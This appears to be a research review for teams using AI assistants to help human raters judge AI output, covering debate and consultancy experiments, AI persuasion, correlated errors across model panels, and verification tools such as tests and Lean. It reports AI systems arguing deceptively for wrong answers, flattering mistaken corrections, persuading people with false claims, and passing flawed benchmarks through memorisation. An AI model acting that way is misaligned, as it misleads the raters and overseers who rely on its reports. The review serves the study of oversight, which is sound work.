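The teams beat both the people and the model by about ten points or more, a gain that few later studies have matched. But the conditions were favorable. Participants saw the correct answer after every question, so they could learn which tactics worked. The researchers also dropped one of the five people in each group, because that person did far better unaided than the others and outperformed the model. More importantly for a designer, no group read a fixed answer or critique from the same model, so the experiment can't separate the effect of asking questions from the effect of the information itself.

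The participants' notes are still a good guide to cross-examination. Some asked for definitions and individual facts before they asked for an answer, so that a wrong answer wouldn't sway them. Some asked the model about each of the four options as a separate true-or-false question and reset the chat between questions, which exposed inconsistencies. On the stories, they asked for a quotation and then searched the text for it. Participants averaged 10.9 turns per exam question and 6.3 per story question.

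The model also tended to accept corrections, including mistaken ones, so a rater who asks "Britain paid for the canal, didn't it?" may only hear her own error repeated. Participants became overconfident too. On 84 of the 100 exam questions, the four people's combined answer reached the maximum confidence of 99%, but only 81% of those answers were right.

### When the adviser argues for a fixed answer

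*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports a harder test, in which the adviser is trying to win. Judges at New York University answered questions about stories they weren't allowed to read. In one condition, they questioned a single "consultant," a person who had read the story and argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time. The judges chose when to stop, and were right in 74% of 96 sessions. In 154 debates between two people who had read the story, each arguing for a different answer, the judges were right 84% of the time and needed fewer rounds (2.7 against 4.0).

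When the consultant argued for the wrong answer, judges believed it 40% of the time. In 52% of the mistakes that followed a consultation, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

The scores are less flattering than the 74%. If *p* is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times she chose to continue, then

score = log₂(*p*) − 0.05 × *t*

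A judge who said 50% at the start and stopped would score −1. Judges who questioned a human consultant averaged −1.24. The penalty for continuing accounts for at most about 0.2 points of that score, so on this measure four rounds of questions left them no better off than answering 50% at the start. Confident mistakes probably lowered the average, since a judge who gives the right answer only a 5% chance scores −4.3 before any penalty.

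GPT-4 was much worse than the human consultants at defending wrong answers. Judges who questioned it were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, and only 74% when it argued for the right one. Cross-examination worked well against GPT-4's false arguments, but newer models may be harder to catch.

### The closest test of interaction alone

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) came closest to varying only whether people could ask questions. It used the same kind of story questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as the expert. In the static debates, judges read a finished transcript in which two copies of the model argued for different answers over three rounds. In the interactive debates, judges could comment or ask questions after each round. The 21 judges gave 953 judgments across these two conditions and two versions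 of consultancy.

Judges were as accurate in static debates as in interactive ones, where they could ask questions, and their overall accuracy in debates was 88%. Khan and colleagues were surprised that questions didn't help, because judges should have been able to use them to steer the debate toward whatever they were unsure about. Their review of the mistakes found that in 67% of the debates judges got wrong, the model arguing for the right answer had chosen poor quotations. The most likely explanation is that questions couldn't fix this, because a judge who hasn't read the story can't know which quotation to ask for.

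Each condition had about 240 judgments, so the study could have missed a difference of about six points in either direction. The judges also had only two chances to speak per debate. The result rules out a large benefit from asking a few questions in a debate. It doesn't rule out a small benefit, or a benefit from the long interrogations that Bowman's participants carried out.

Consultancy is closer to the choice between a critique and a chat, because the rater deals with one AI. In the static version, judges read a log of GPT-4-Turbo questioning the consultant, rather than a fixed critique. In the interactive version, they asked their own questions. Khan and colleagues found no significant difference between these either. The advantage of debate was statistically weaker when judges asked their own questions (*p* = 0.048, against 0.001), which may hint that their questions helped a little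 with a single adviser. In both versions, judges usually made mistakes because, as researchers at New York University also found, they couldn't tell an honest consultant who had no contrary evidence from a dishonest one who was hiding it.

Adding judges raised accuracy much more than letting them question the assistant. Pooling several people's answers, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy in debates from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Pooling also raised accuracy on Bowman's story questions, from 76.8% to 86.0%. If questioning the assistant takes as long as having a second rater read the critique, the second rater is probably the better use of the time.

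### What newer studies add

No experiment on AI-assisted labeling appears to compare a fixed critique with open questioning while keeping everything else the same. Several recent studies come close, but each differs from that comparison in some respect.

*Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), from the Swedish company WirelessCar, has the most similar setting. Developers there tried two versions of a tool, one that opened with an AI-written review and one that answered questions on demand. Overall they preferred the version with the review, but their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. The study compared the versions by what developers liked, not by how many bugs they caught.

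He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, compared two ways of explaining an AI's predictions, a chat interface and a dashboard. People who used the chat understood the AI better and trusted it more, but both groups clearly over-relied on the AI. The researchers suspect that both kinds of explanation gave people an illusion of understanding.

Structured discussion has done better. In *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (Ma and Zheng, 2024), people judging applicants for graduate school gave their opinion on each aspect of an application, discussed their disagreements with the AI, and then updated their decision. They relied on the AI more appropriately and performed better than people given conventional AI explanations. But the method also made them state their own views in detail, which may have helped as much as the discussion.

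The model with the best test scores may not be the best one to talk to. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) collected 7,336 conversations in which people tried to answer MMLU questions with one of two models. How accurately a model answered alone did not predict how accurately people answered with its help, so a team has to test a chat assistant with raters.

### More chances to persuade

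Conversation makes AI more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), talking to GPT-4o about a political issue changed people's opinions 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written, and the difference was 52% for GPT-4.5. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes, so people who had them also received more material than people who read the message.

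The amount of material the AI presents seems to matter a lot. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people argue for British policy positions by text. The AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did, on a 100-point scale. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly. When the researchers limited its messages to about 55 words and delayed them by about 92 seconds, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The AI's effect fell by 4.2 points, and it did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

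People were poor at noticing false claims. The share of inaccurate claims barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that the other side had made things up, and false claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones. The effect on opinions faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 over a median of ten months, but that doesn't help a labeling team, because raters record their labels minutes after the conversation.

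Persuading people is a different task from helping them judge. The policy questions had no correct answer, and the researchers had told the AI to change people's minds. A rater's assistant normally isn't told to do that, and the rater may have the source in front of her. The quiz experiment in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) is closer to rating. People earned a reward for their answers while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to persuade them to choose a particular one. Their accuracy rose when it argued for the right answer and fell when it argued for the wrong one, and it was more persuasive than paid humans in both cases. Its influence weakened over repeated interactions, so raters who use an assistant every day might grow more resistant.

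A fixed critique limits how much the assistant can add, but fixed text can still mislead in the same way. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that AI explanations made people rely more on the AI's predictions but didn't make people more accurate. Persuasive explanations also made response times longer and more variable.

### Between a fixed text and an open chat

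A team could give raters the critique with a short menu of questions, based on the tactics that worked for Bowman's participants:

- Which passage in the source supports this?
- What is the best evidence against your conclusion?
- Is this claim true? (asked of a fresh copy of the model that hasn't seen the critique)

If the assistant answers a menu of questions in advance, every rater who clicks a question sees the same reply, and no rater can lead the assistant toward her own mistake. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that questions designed to make people reason about an AI's answer can help them spot flawed claims. But raters may stop looking beyond the menu. The same study has a useful design for testing a similar problem. When the AI asked users clarifying questions, they later saw one flawed answer with an error in an area the questions had covered and another with an error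 elsewhere.

*Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) describes a fact-checking chatbot that takes people through five scripted steps, starting with whether a picture matches its caption and ending with a summary of the evidence. The script makes conversations comparable, but a rater may have no chance to raise a suspicion of her own.

Limits on turns should include a minimum. In a quarter of the New York University debates that judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after one round. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring at least two rounds, and another whenever a judge changes her mind, so that someone can challenge her new reasoning. Capping the length of each reply may be more useful than setting a low limit on turns, since it gives raters fewer claims to check. However, Hackenburg and colleagues changed length and speed together, so their study doesn't isolate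 the effect of length, and people also felt they had learned less from the shorter, slower messages.

Logs make conversations easier to audit. Michael's judges gave a probability at every turn, and a team that did the same could see which reply changed a rater's mind. The team should hide these probabilities from the assistant because it might adapt to them. A second rater can read the log and look for leading questions or claims the first rater never checked. Khan's static consultancies suggest that reading someone else's questions may work about as well as asking one's own, although an AI asked the questions in those logs.

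A pilot could test this by giving each item to three raters. One reads the fixed critique, one questions the assistant, and one reads the log of that conversation without seeing the questioner's label. The questioner and the log reader see the same words, so a consistent difference between them across many items would show what asking the questions adds. If log readers do as well as questioners, one conversation can serve every rater on an item.

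## How should several assistants be combined?

A team can run more than one assistant on the same item. Suppose two of them check the Suez answer. Both object to the claim about the British government, in different words, and one also objects to a date in the second paragraph that is in fact correct. The team could show the rater:

- every critique, so she reads three complaints about two passages;
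- a merged list of two complaints, perhaps with a note that both assistants made one of them;
- only the complaint on which the assistants agree, which here leaves out the mistaken one;
- only the complaint on which they disagree, so she rules on the date while the team accepts the other complaint unchecked;
- only the complaints that survive a check, in which one assistant examines what the other has written.

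### What three assistants catch

If *k* independent assistants each catch a flaw with probability *r*, they all miss it with probability (1 − *r*)^*k*. Therefore

chance that at least one catches it = 1 − (1 − *r*)^*k*

False alarms accumulate in the same way. If each assistant wrongly flags a sound answer with probability *f*, the probability that at least one of the *k* assistants does so is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

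Suppose 20 of 100 answers contain a false claim, and each of three assistants flags 60% of the flawed answers and 10% of the sound ones.

| Answers the rater sees | Flawed (of 20) | Sound (of 80) | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by one assistant working alone | 12.0 | 8.0 | 60% |
| Flagged by at least one of three | 18.7 | 21.7 | 46% |
| Flagged by at least two of three | 13.0 | 2.2 | 85% |
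| Flagged by all three | 4.3 | 0.1 | 98% |

Showing every flag from every assistant catches nearly all the flaws, but more than half the flags are false. Showing only the flags that at least two assistants raise seems like a good option, since it does better than a single assistant on both flaws caught and false flags. An assistant that checks another's critiques can only remove flags. If it confirms 90% of the correct flags and 30% of the false ones, the single assistant's 12 correct and 8 false flags become 10.8 and 2.4.

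### Models from different developers share mistakes

The assistants' errors are correlated, but all these figures assume they are independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

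Some of this overlap comes from bad gold labels. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 models it examined got "wrong," and the models sometimes agreed with one another because the test was flawed.

The same pattern appears when models act as judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or left it open. The gold label was the majority view of 100 people. The paper converts the average correlation between the judges' errors, *ρ*, into an equivalent number of independent judges:

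effective number of judges = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *ρ*)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time. On two other sets of items, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. However, a team would need gold labels to identify the best judge, which wasn't the same on every set.

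Newer models still tend to make the same mistakes as each other. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. The correlation between leading models and small open ones was only about 0.07, and a panel of six leading and five small models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges. But the small models were much less accurate, so the larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. On a harder set of questions about safety, the larger panel did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%.

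Using a different kind of judge may not help either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of Jev, a different type of judge, and using the two types in sequence brought only small gains. Teams that want one assistant to check another face the same risk, since a checker prone to the same errors will confirm them.

In a simple model of shared errors, the three assistants in the example react identically to a share *ρ* of answers and independently to the rest. The correlation between any two of them is then *ρ*, and the number of flaws they catch beyond those one assistant would catch is multiplied by 1 − *ρ*. At *ρ* = 0.56, the three flag 14 sound answers and 15 of the 20 flawed ones, compared with 19 of the flawed ones if they were independent. Unanimous flags lose most of their advantage over one assistant's flags.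 They cover 8.6 flawed answers and 4.5 sound ones, so 66% of them are right, compared with 60% for one assistant. The 0.56 figure comes from choosing between answers rather than finding flaws, so a team should measure the correlation on its own items.

A model's mistakes overlap less with people's than with another model's. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports that the errors of Claude Sonnet and Gemini on safety-related judgments had a correlation of 0.60, while the correlation between people's errors and either model's was 0.41. The rater's unaided judgment may therefore be a better second opinion than another assistant's, provided the team records it before the assistants influence it.

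### How people respond to a panel

*More Isn't Always Better* tested whether opinions from more AIs help a person make decisions. In the main study, 260 crowd workers, working in Japanese, each made 50 predictions from short profiles on one of three questions: whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see a partner again. They answered before and after reading the predictions and explanations of one, three or five AIs. Every AI was right on 35 of the 50 cases, so the larger panels didn't contain more accurate AIs.

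People were right about 64% of the time before they saw any advice. On the income task, their final accuracy averaged 70.6% with one AI and 73.7% with three. On the dating task, the median rose from 64% to 68%. Both differences were significant, but the number of AIs had no significant effect on predictions about reoffending. Five AIs were not significantly better than one on any task. These results give a designer no reason to use five AIs instead of three, though with only about 30 people in each group, they don't show that five are worse.

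The split within the panel mattered more than its size. The table shows how often people with five advisers switched to the majority's answer after starting with a different one.

| AIs for and against | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| 4–1 | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| 3–2 | 30% | 21% | 28% |

A single dissenting AI made people more likely to keep their own answer, whether it was right or wrong. On the income task with panels of three AIs, people who were right at first kept their answer against a wrong majority 21% of the time when the panel was unanimous and 60% when one AI dissented. But people who were wrong at first accepted a correct majority's answer only 46% of the time when one AI dissented, compared with 90% when the panel was unanimous. On all three tasks, people who initially disagreed with the majority ended up slightly less accurate when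 an AI dissented (47% to 51%) than when the panel was unanimous (53% to 57%). With five AIs split three to two, advice didn't significantly improve accuracy on any task.

The evidence is thin for the study's claim that part of this deference comes from pressure to conform. One participant wrote that "repeated similar opinions felt pressuring," but average ratings of felt pressure stayed below 2 on a scale from 0 to 6 and didn't rise significantly with panel size. Among another 88 people, giving the three AIs names, photographs and a conversational tone didn't significantly change accuracy or how often people followed the majority. Participants also had good reason to follow a unanimous panel, because such panels were usually right. When assistants share a blind spot, though, raters on a labeling team may mistake the assistants' agreement for independent confirmation.

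Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, found a similar trade-off with one extra opinion. Crowd workers decided whether 20 movie reviews were positive or negative, with help from an AI that was right on 15 of them. In the first experiment, with 428 people, some also saw another worker's judgment. Seeing it made them less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong but more likely to reject it when it was right, and their accuracy didn't change significantly.

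In a second experiment, 516 people saw the same kind of second opinion, but the researchers told some of them that it came from another AI. The supposed source made no significant difference. In two of the four groups with second opinions, accuracy was significantly lower than with the AI alone.

Poor advice may explain some of this. The workers whose opinions disagreed most with the AI matched it on only 30% of reviews. Since there were only two labels and the AI was wrong on five reviews, those workers were right at most 55% of the time. An assistant chosen because it often disagrees may therefore be inaccurate.

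Lu and colleagues ran a third experiment with 336 people. Some could request a second opinion, while a control group never saw any. The trade-off remained across everyone who had this option. Those who requested at least one opinion followed the AI's mistakes less often without rejecting more of its correct answers, but only when the opinions came from workers who usually agreed with the AI. This comparison is less reliable than the others because people chose whether to ask, although the researchers compared those who asked with similar people in the control group.

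Showing people several answers from one model doesn't ensure that they pick the right one. Shi and colleagues gave raters up to three possible answers from Claude Sonnet, in random order and each with a short rationale. On two of the eight sets of items, when the model's top answer was wrong but another listed answer was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% and 16% of the time. The two opposed fact-checks in the DeepMind study made no significant difference.

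### Sending people only the disagreements

A team can also show the rater only the answers on which the assistants disagree. In *Double Triangle Annotation* (Yi, 2026), two models transcribed entries from French medical directories printed between 1887 and 1906. Each entry had fields such as a doctor's name, address and consulting hours. The system accepted the models' answer for a field if they agreed, and otherwise a person looked at the page and both versions and decided. A different pair of models and another person repeated the process, and a final reviewer settled any differences between the two results.

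Yi measured accuracy on one page with 380 fields. The four models got between 4.4% and 14.1% of words wrong. After people settled the conflicts, the error rate was 3.0% for one pair and 0.8% for the other, and the final review reduced it to 0.3%. The 3.0% rate is partly due to a person who accidentally left an entire entry blank.

People settled 18% of the fields for one pair and 26% for the other, and the final reviewer corrected 4%. That makes 186 human decisions for 380 fields, so the full procedure needs more human work than any one of those percentages suggests. In a larger collection of 13,595 fields, people settled 12% and 14%, and the reviewer corrected 7%. But Yi had first removed 150 of the 210 columns of text, mostly because the models disagreed too much on them. Before the removal, the pairs disagreed on 20% and 25% of fields.

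One of the two errors left on the test page shows how models can agree on a wrong reading. The surname "Taibout" was split across two lines, and three of the four models misread the hyphen as a letter. One pair agreed on "Taitbout," so nobody checked it. The other pair disagreed, but the person chose the same wrong spelling, so the final comparison found no conflict. Yi also checked 60 randomly chosen fields on which models had agreed and found no errors, but a sample that small could easily miss an error rate of 3% or 4%.

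Agreement between models is stronger evidence in transcription than in most rating work. A name can be misspelled in many ways, so two models that both err will often produce different spellings, which alerts a person. If the only labels are "accurate" and "inaccurate," two models that are both wrong always agree, so random checks of the agreed items matter even more than in transcription.

### When a second assistant is worth the reading

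The example with 100 answers also shows how much of the rater's time a second assistant takes. Each assistant flags 20 answers, 12 of them flawed. If the correlation is 0.56, about five of the second assistant's flags are new, and about two of those are right. Suppose that each flag takes three minutes to check and that two flags on the same answer concern the same passage. If the team merges duplicates, the rater spends about 16 minutes on the new flags, or 7.5 minutes per additional flaw. If she has to check all 20 of the second assistant's flags, she spends an hour, or 28 minutes per additional flaw. A third assistant would take about 13 minutes per additional flaw even with merging, because the first two have already found most of the flaws it catches.

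A second assistant is worth the extra checking time if it finds flaws that the first misses and those flaws are serious enough to justify the checking. A team can test the first condition by running both assistants on items with gold labels and counting the valid and false complaints that only the second one makes. A model from another developer is worth trying, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. The rater must also be able to tell good complaints from bad ones. If she accepts most of what she reads, a longer list will lead her to mark more sound answers as flawed, and the team would do better to show her fewer complaints or pay for a second person's independent judgment.

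## Which tools let raters check the output themselves?

A critique from one assistant or five is still a claim, and the rater has to decide whether to believe it. A tool gives her a result that doesn't depend on the assistant's word. If a critique says that French investors helped pay for the Suez Canal, she can search for a history of the canal company and read who bought the shares. The assistant may still influence her by choosing the search query or writing the test, so she also has to judge whether the check was a good one.

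### What each tool can show

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running code and tests | Code, inputs and expected results | A pass, a failure or an error message | Whether the expected results are right, or what other inputs would do |
| Generating test cases | The code or the user's request | New tests to run | Whether the tests match what the user wanted |
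| Search with links | A question or claim | Pages the rater can open | Whether the pages are right, or what better sources exist |
| Recalculation | Figures and a formula | The correct result for those figures | Whether they are the right figures and formula |
| Comparing versions | Two versions of a file | The lines that differ | Whether the change is correct, or breaks something elsewhere |
| Agent-log viewer | The record of an agent's actions | A timeline or diagram | Whether the actions were sensible, or what the log left out |
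| Uncertainty highlighting | The output and the model's uncertainty about each part | Shaded words or passages | Whether a shaded claim is false or an unshaded one true |
| Proof checker | A formal statement and a formal proof | Acceptance or an error | Whether the formal statement says what its author meant |

Suppose an AI-written report says that sales grew 40%, from $2.0 million to $2.6 million. A rater who calculates the growth in a spreadsheet gets 30%, so the percentage is wrong. But if the $2.6 million comes from the wrong year, the spreadsheet result will be wrong too.

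Highlighting is the weakest check in the table because the uncertainty scores usually come from the model that wrote the output. A rater can use them to decide where to look, but not to confirm whether the output is correct.

Raters can still miss flaws when they have access to a tool. In the CriticGPT study, for example, contractors missed bugs.

### Running a failing test

Suppose an online shop asks an AI to add free shipping "on orders of $50 or more" and charge $5 on smaller orders. A rater has to judge the new code. The assistant's critique says that the code wrongly charges for shipping when an order comes to exactly $50, and suggests this test:

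```
def test_order_of_exactly_50():
    assert shipping_cost(50) == 0
```

The second line is an assertion, a statement that must be true for the test to pass. The rater runs the test and it fails, because the function returned 5. She now knows, without having to trust the critique, that the code charges $5 on a $50 order. But she still has to check the request. It says "$50 or more," so the code is wrong. If it had said "over $50," the test would be wrong instead.

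She should also read the error message, since a test can fail because of a missing file or library. To confirm the cause, she can change "greater than 50" in the code to "at least 50" and rerun the test. Even if the test passes, it has checked only one amount, so the code could still be wrong for an order of $49.99.

### Judging the tests

An assistant can write dozens of tests in seconds, but raters are not very good at judging whether a test expects the right thing. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), 86 Python programmers judged AI-written assertions. They correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. Poor explanations increased their confidence and cut the odds of a correct judgment by 42%, which would reduce a 60% chance of being right to about 47%.

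*Beyond Test Presence* (2026) compared about 180,000 test files written by AI agents with about 25,000 written by people. The AI tests covered a wider variety of edge cases (scoring 0.62 against 0.32), but 11.6% of their assertions were ambiguous or impossible to classify, compared with 1.5% of people's. They also scored worse on flakiness (0.41 against 0.30), the tendency to pass on one run and fail on the next when the code hasn't changed. The flakiness scores are rough because the study inferred them from the structure of the tests without running them. A rater can check for flakiness by running a failing test several times.

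### The SWE-bench Verified audit

Professional programmers also write tests that reject correct code. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects that AI companies used to compare coding models. The model receives a description of the problem and the existing code, and its solution counts only if it passes hidden tests. Three experts had reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

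OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any flaws they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 82 problems (59.4%).

In 49 problems, the tests were too narrow and required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests imports a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In 26 problems, the tests were too broad and checked for things the description didn't specify. For example, one description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, while its tests cover three. The other 7 problems had other flaws.

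The auditors chose problems that models often failed, so 59.4% is not an estimate of the share of flawed problems in the whole benchmark. But the 82 flawed problems they found mean that at least 16.4% of the 500 are flawed. If no correct solution could pass those 82, a flawless programmer would score at most 83.6%. The best model had already reached 80.9%.

A model can pass a narrow test if it has memorized the original solution. OpenAI found signs that every leading model it tested had seen some of the problems or solutions in training. In one case, the hidden tests required a particular parameter, and GPT-5.2 recalled from the project's release notes that this parameter might have been added.

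OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. According to the news aggregator NeuronFeed, OpenAI later found serious flaws in about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public tasks too. When code fails a test, a rater should therefore check that the test matches the user's request before concluding that the code is wrong.

### Reading what an agent did

Some raters have to judge an AI agent's entire run, and the log can be very long. *Atlas* (2026), which presents a viewer for research agents, describes a 90-minute run that retrieved 207 papers and produced 24 hypotheses and 40 experiments.

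Raw logs are hard to use under time pressure. In *Graphectory Viewer* (2026), five people used a command-line viewer to try to answer five questions each about coding agents' runs. They had ten minutes and gave 2 correct answers out of a possible 25. They all then tried the graphical viewer the study was testing, so practice could explain part of any improvement.

Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGUI*, made a fairer comparison. Eight people answered questions about one agent run in AgentGUI and a different run in an existing dashboard, with half using the dashboard first. AgentGUI visually separates an agent's reasoning from its actions and shows how long each step took. With AgentGUI, people averaged 90 seconds per question and 93% accuracy, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with the dashboard. A single score of 50% on the dashboard accounts for part of the accuracy gap.

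The questions were about facts in the log, such as which files the agent had produced, and participants received guidance on where to find the answers. A rater deciding whether an agent cheated must first notice the suspicious step, which is harder. A team choosing a viewer should test it on logs with known misbehavior.

Some tools let raters experiment with agents as well as read their output. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) describes a tool that lets people return to an earlier message, edit it, run the agents again from there and compare the two sessions. If a critique blames a failure on one bad instruction, a rater can correct the instruction and see whether the agents succeed. The rater would need several runs of each version, because agents can behave differently each time even when nothing has changed.

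Many viewers come out before anyone has tested whether they help. *Agent ATO* (Kawamoto, Higo and Kula, 2026) presents a viewer that sorts a coding agent's log into searching, reading, editing and running code, but leaves testing whether the viewer saves effort to future work.

### What highlighted words mean

Word-level highlighting relies on the probabilities that a language model assigns to each piece of text as it writes. In the medical experiment described earlier, Villavicencio and colleagues calculated the uncertainty of a word as

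uncertainty = 1 − exp(average log-probability of the word's pieces)

If a word has three pieces with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, its uncertainty is about 29%. Darker shading means higher uncertainty, and readers could set a threshold to hide the shading on less uncertain words.

The shading measures how predictable the wording was, not whether the claim is true. In the Suez answer, the model might give "paid for" and "financed" similar probabilities, so the shading would mark a harmless choice of words. If the model gave "British" a very high probability, the actual mistake would stay unmarked.

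Highlighting can still be useful if it leads raters to check the right claims. The study design in *U-Lens* (2026) could test this. Its 18 participants could verify only a limited number of statements in a long AI answer. They had to choose which ones to check, then prepare a more reliable version of the answer for someone else. A rating team could use the same design with gold labels and count how many checks went to false statements.

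### 722 mathematics manuscripts

Lean, a programming language for mathematics, offers the strictest check. A mathematician or an AI writes a theorem and its proof in Lean, and a computer checks every step. A reviewer still has to make sure the proof adds no unproved assumptions and doesn't contain the keyword "sorry," which makes Lean skip a missing step.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI says that "many of the proofs" have Lean versions and promises more. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version.

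The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated a central argument in one and a construction used in the other two. It also revised 14 more, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found that only one was formally verified. An earlier release, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, had only ten results, but each came with a Lean proof.

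Lean can accept a proof even when the formal statement doesn't match what its author meant. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, a famous unsolved problem, but leaves out "primes" in the formal version. Lean would accept a trivial proof, because every even number is the sum of its two halves. Epoch AI, a research institute that tests AI models, warns that its own set of 68 formalized problems may still contain such errors because its staff are not Lean experts. It had an AI formalize 18 of them.

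The formal proof can also differ from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, asked GPT-6 Astra to translate into Lean a false proof of a true statement about *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1. The proof factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², but at *x* = 0 the expression is 1 and that product is −1. The model used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted the result. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted it might conclude that the original proof was sound.

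Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. OpenAI had announced the proof in September, and it came from the same model as the 722 manuscripts. The paper claims that bounds on *m* + 4 derivatives of one function are enough to control another function and its first *m* derivatives. The corresponding Lean code requires bounds on *m* + 5 derivatives, so it proves a weaker result.

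GPT-6 Astra pointed out this difference in under four minutes and gave the page and line numbers, so a reader can check it in both documents. The model's agreement alone would be weak evidence, because the request identified the part of the proof that looked suspicious.

The mismatch doesn't show that the paper is wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that it is. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, while OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

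How much reading Lean saves depends on what the rater has to label. If she has to label whether a theorem is true, Lean can check the proof, and she only has to read the formal statement and the definitions it uses. If she has to judge the written proof, she still has to read it.

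## How much time should each item get?

A rater who opens three pages to check a claim about the Suez Canal, or reruns a failing test, has less time for the rest of the output, so a team also has to decide how long she should spend on each item.

### Accuracy as a curve

Suppose a rater labels answers as accurate or inaccurate. With no time at all she can only guess, and is right half the time. More time makes her more accurate, but each minute adds less than the one before because she finds the obvious flaws first. With invented numbers, her accuracy after *t* minutes might be

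accuracy = 50% + 40% × (1 − e^(−*t*/5))

The first five minutes add 25 percentage points, the next five add 9, and the ten after that add fewer than 5. She never gets past 90%, because there are some flaws she can't find no matter how long she looks.

An assistant can improve this curve by speeding up her search, for instance by pointing to the paragraph with the suspicious claim. It can also raise her ceiling by revealing flaws she would never have found. In the table, the first assistant doubles her speed and the second raises her ceiling to 98%.

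| Minutes per item | Alone | With faster search | With a higher ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 78% | 72% |
| 5 | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| 10 | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| 20 | 89% | 90% | 97% |

The first assistant does better with a three-minute limit and the second with a ten-minute limit, so a team that pilots only one limit could choose the wrong assistant.

An AI assistant may also lead a rater to stop early. If it shows a verdict that is right 75% of the time, she can score 75% in a few seconds by copying it. That is better than she would do in three minutes of unaided work, but if she would otherwise have spent ten minutes, her accuracy drops from 85% to 75%. A team that records only the time saved will count this as a success.

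### Five quick ratings or one careful one

A team with 15 minutes to spend on an item can give it to one rater or divide it among several and take a majority vote. If each of three raters is right with probability *p* and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

At 70% accuracy per rater, that gives 78.4%. Five such raters reach 83.7%.

Whether several quick ratings beat one careful rating depends on how accuracy rises with time. In the table's "alone" column, a majority vote of five three-minute ratings, each 68% accurate, would be right 81% of the time, while one person with 15 minutes would be right 88% of the time. With the faster search, five quick ratings would reach 93% and one careful rating 90%. But the majority figures assume that raters make independent errors, which is unlikely when they all use the same assistant.

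Even unassisted raters tend to fail on the same items. In the DeepMind study, individual raters were right 75.1% of the time. If their errors were independent, a majority vote of five raters would be right about 90% of the time. The actual majority vote, with about 5.5 ratings per sentence, was right only 80.6% of the time.

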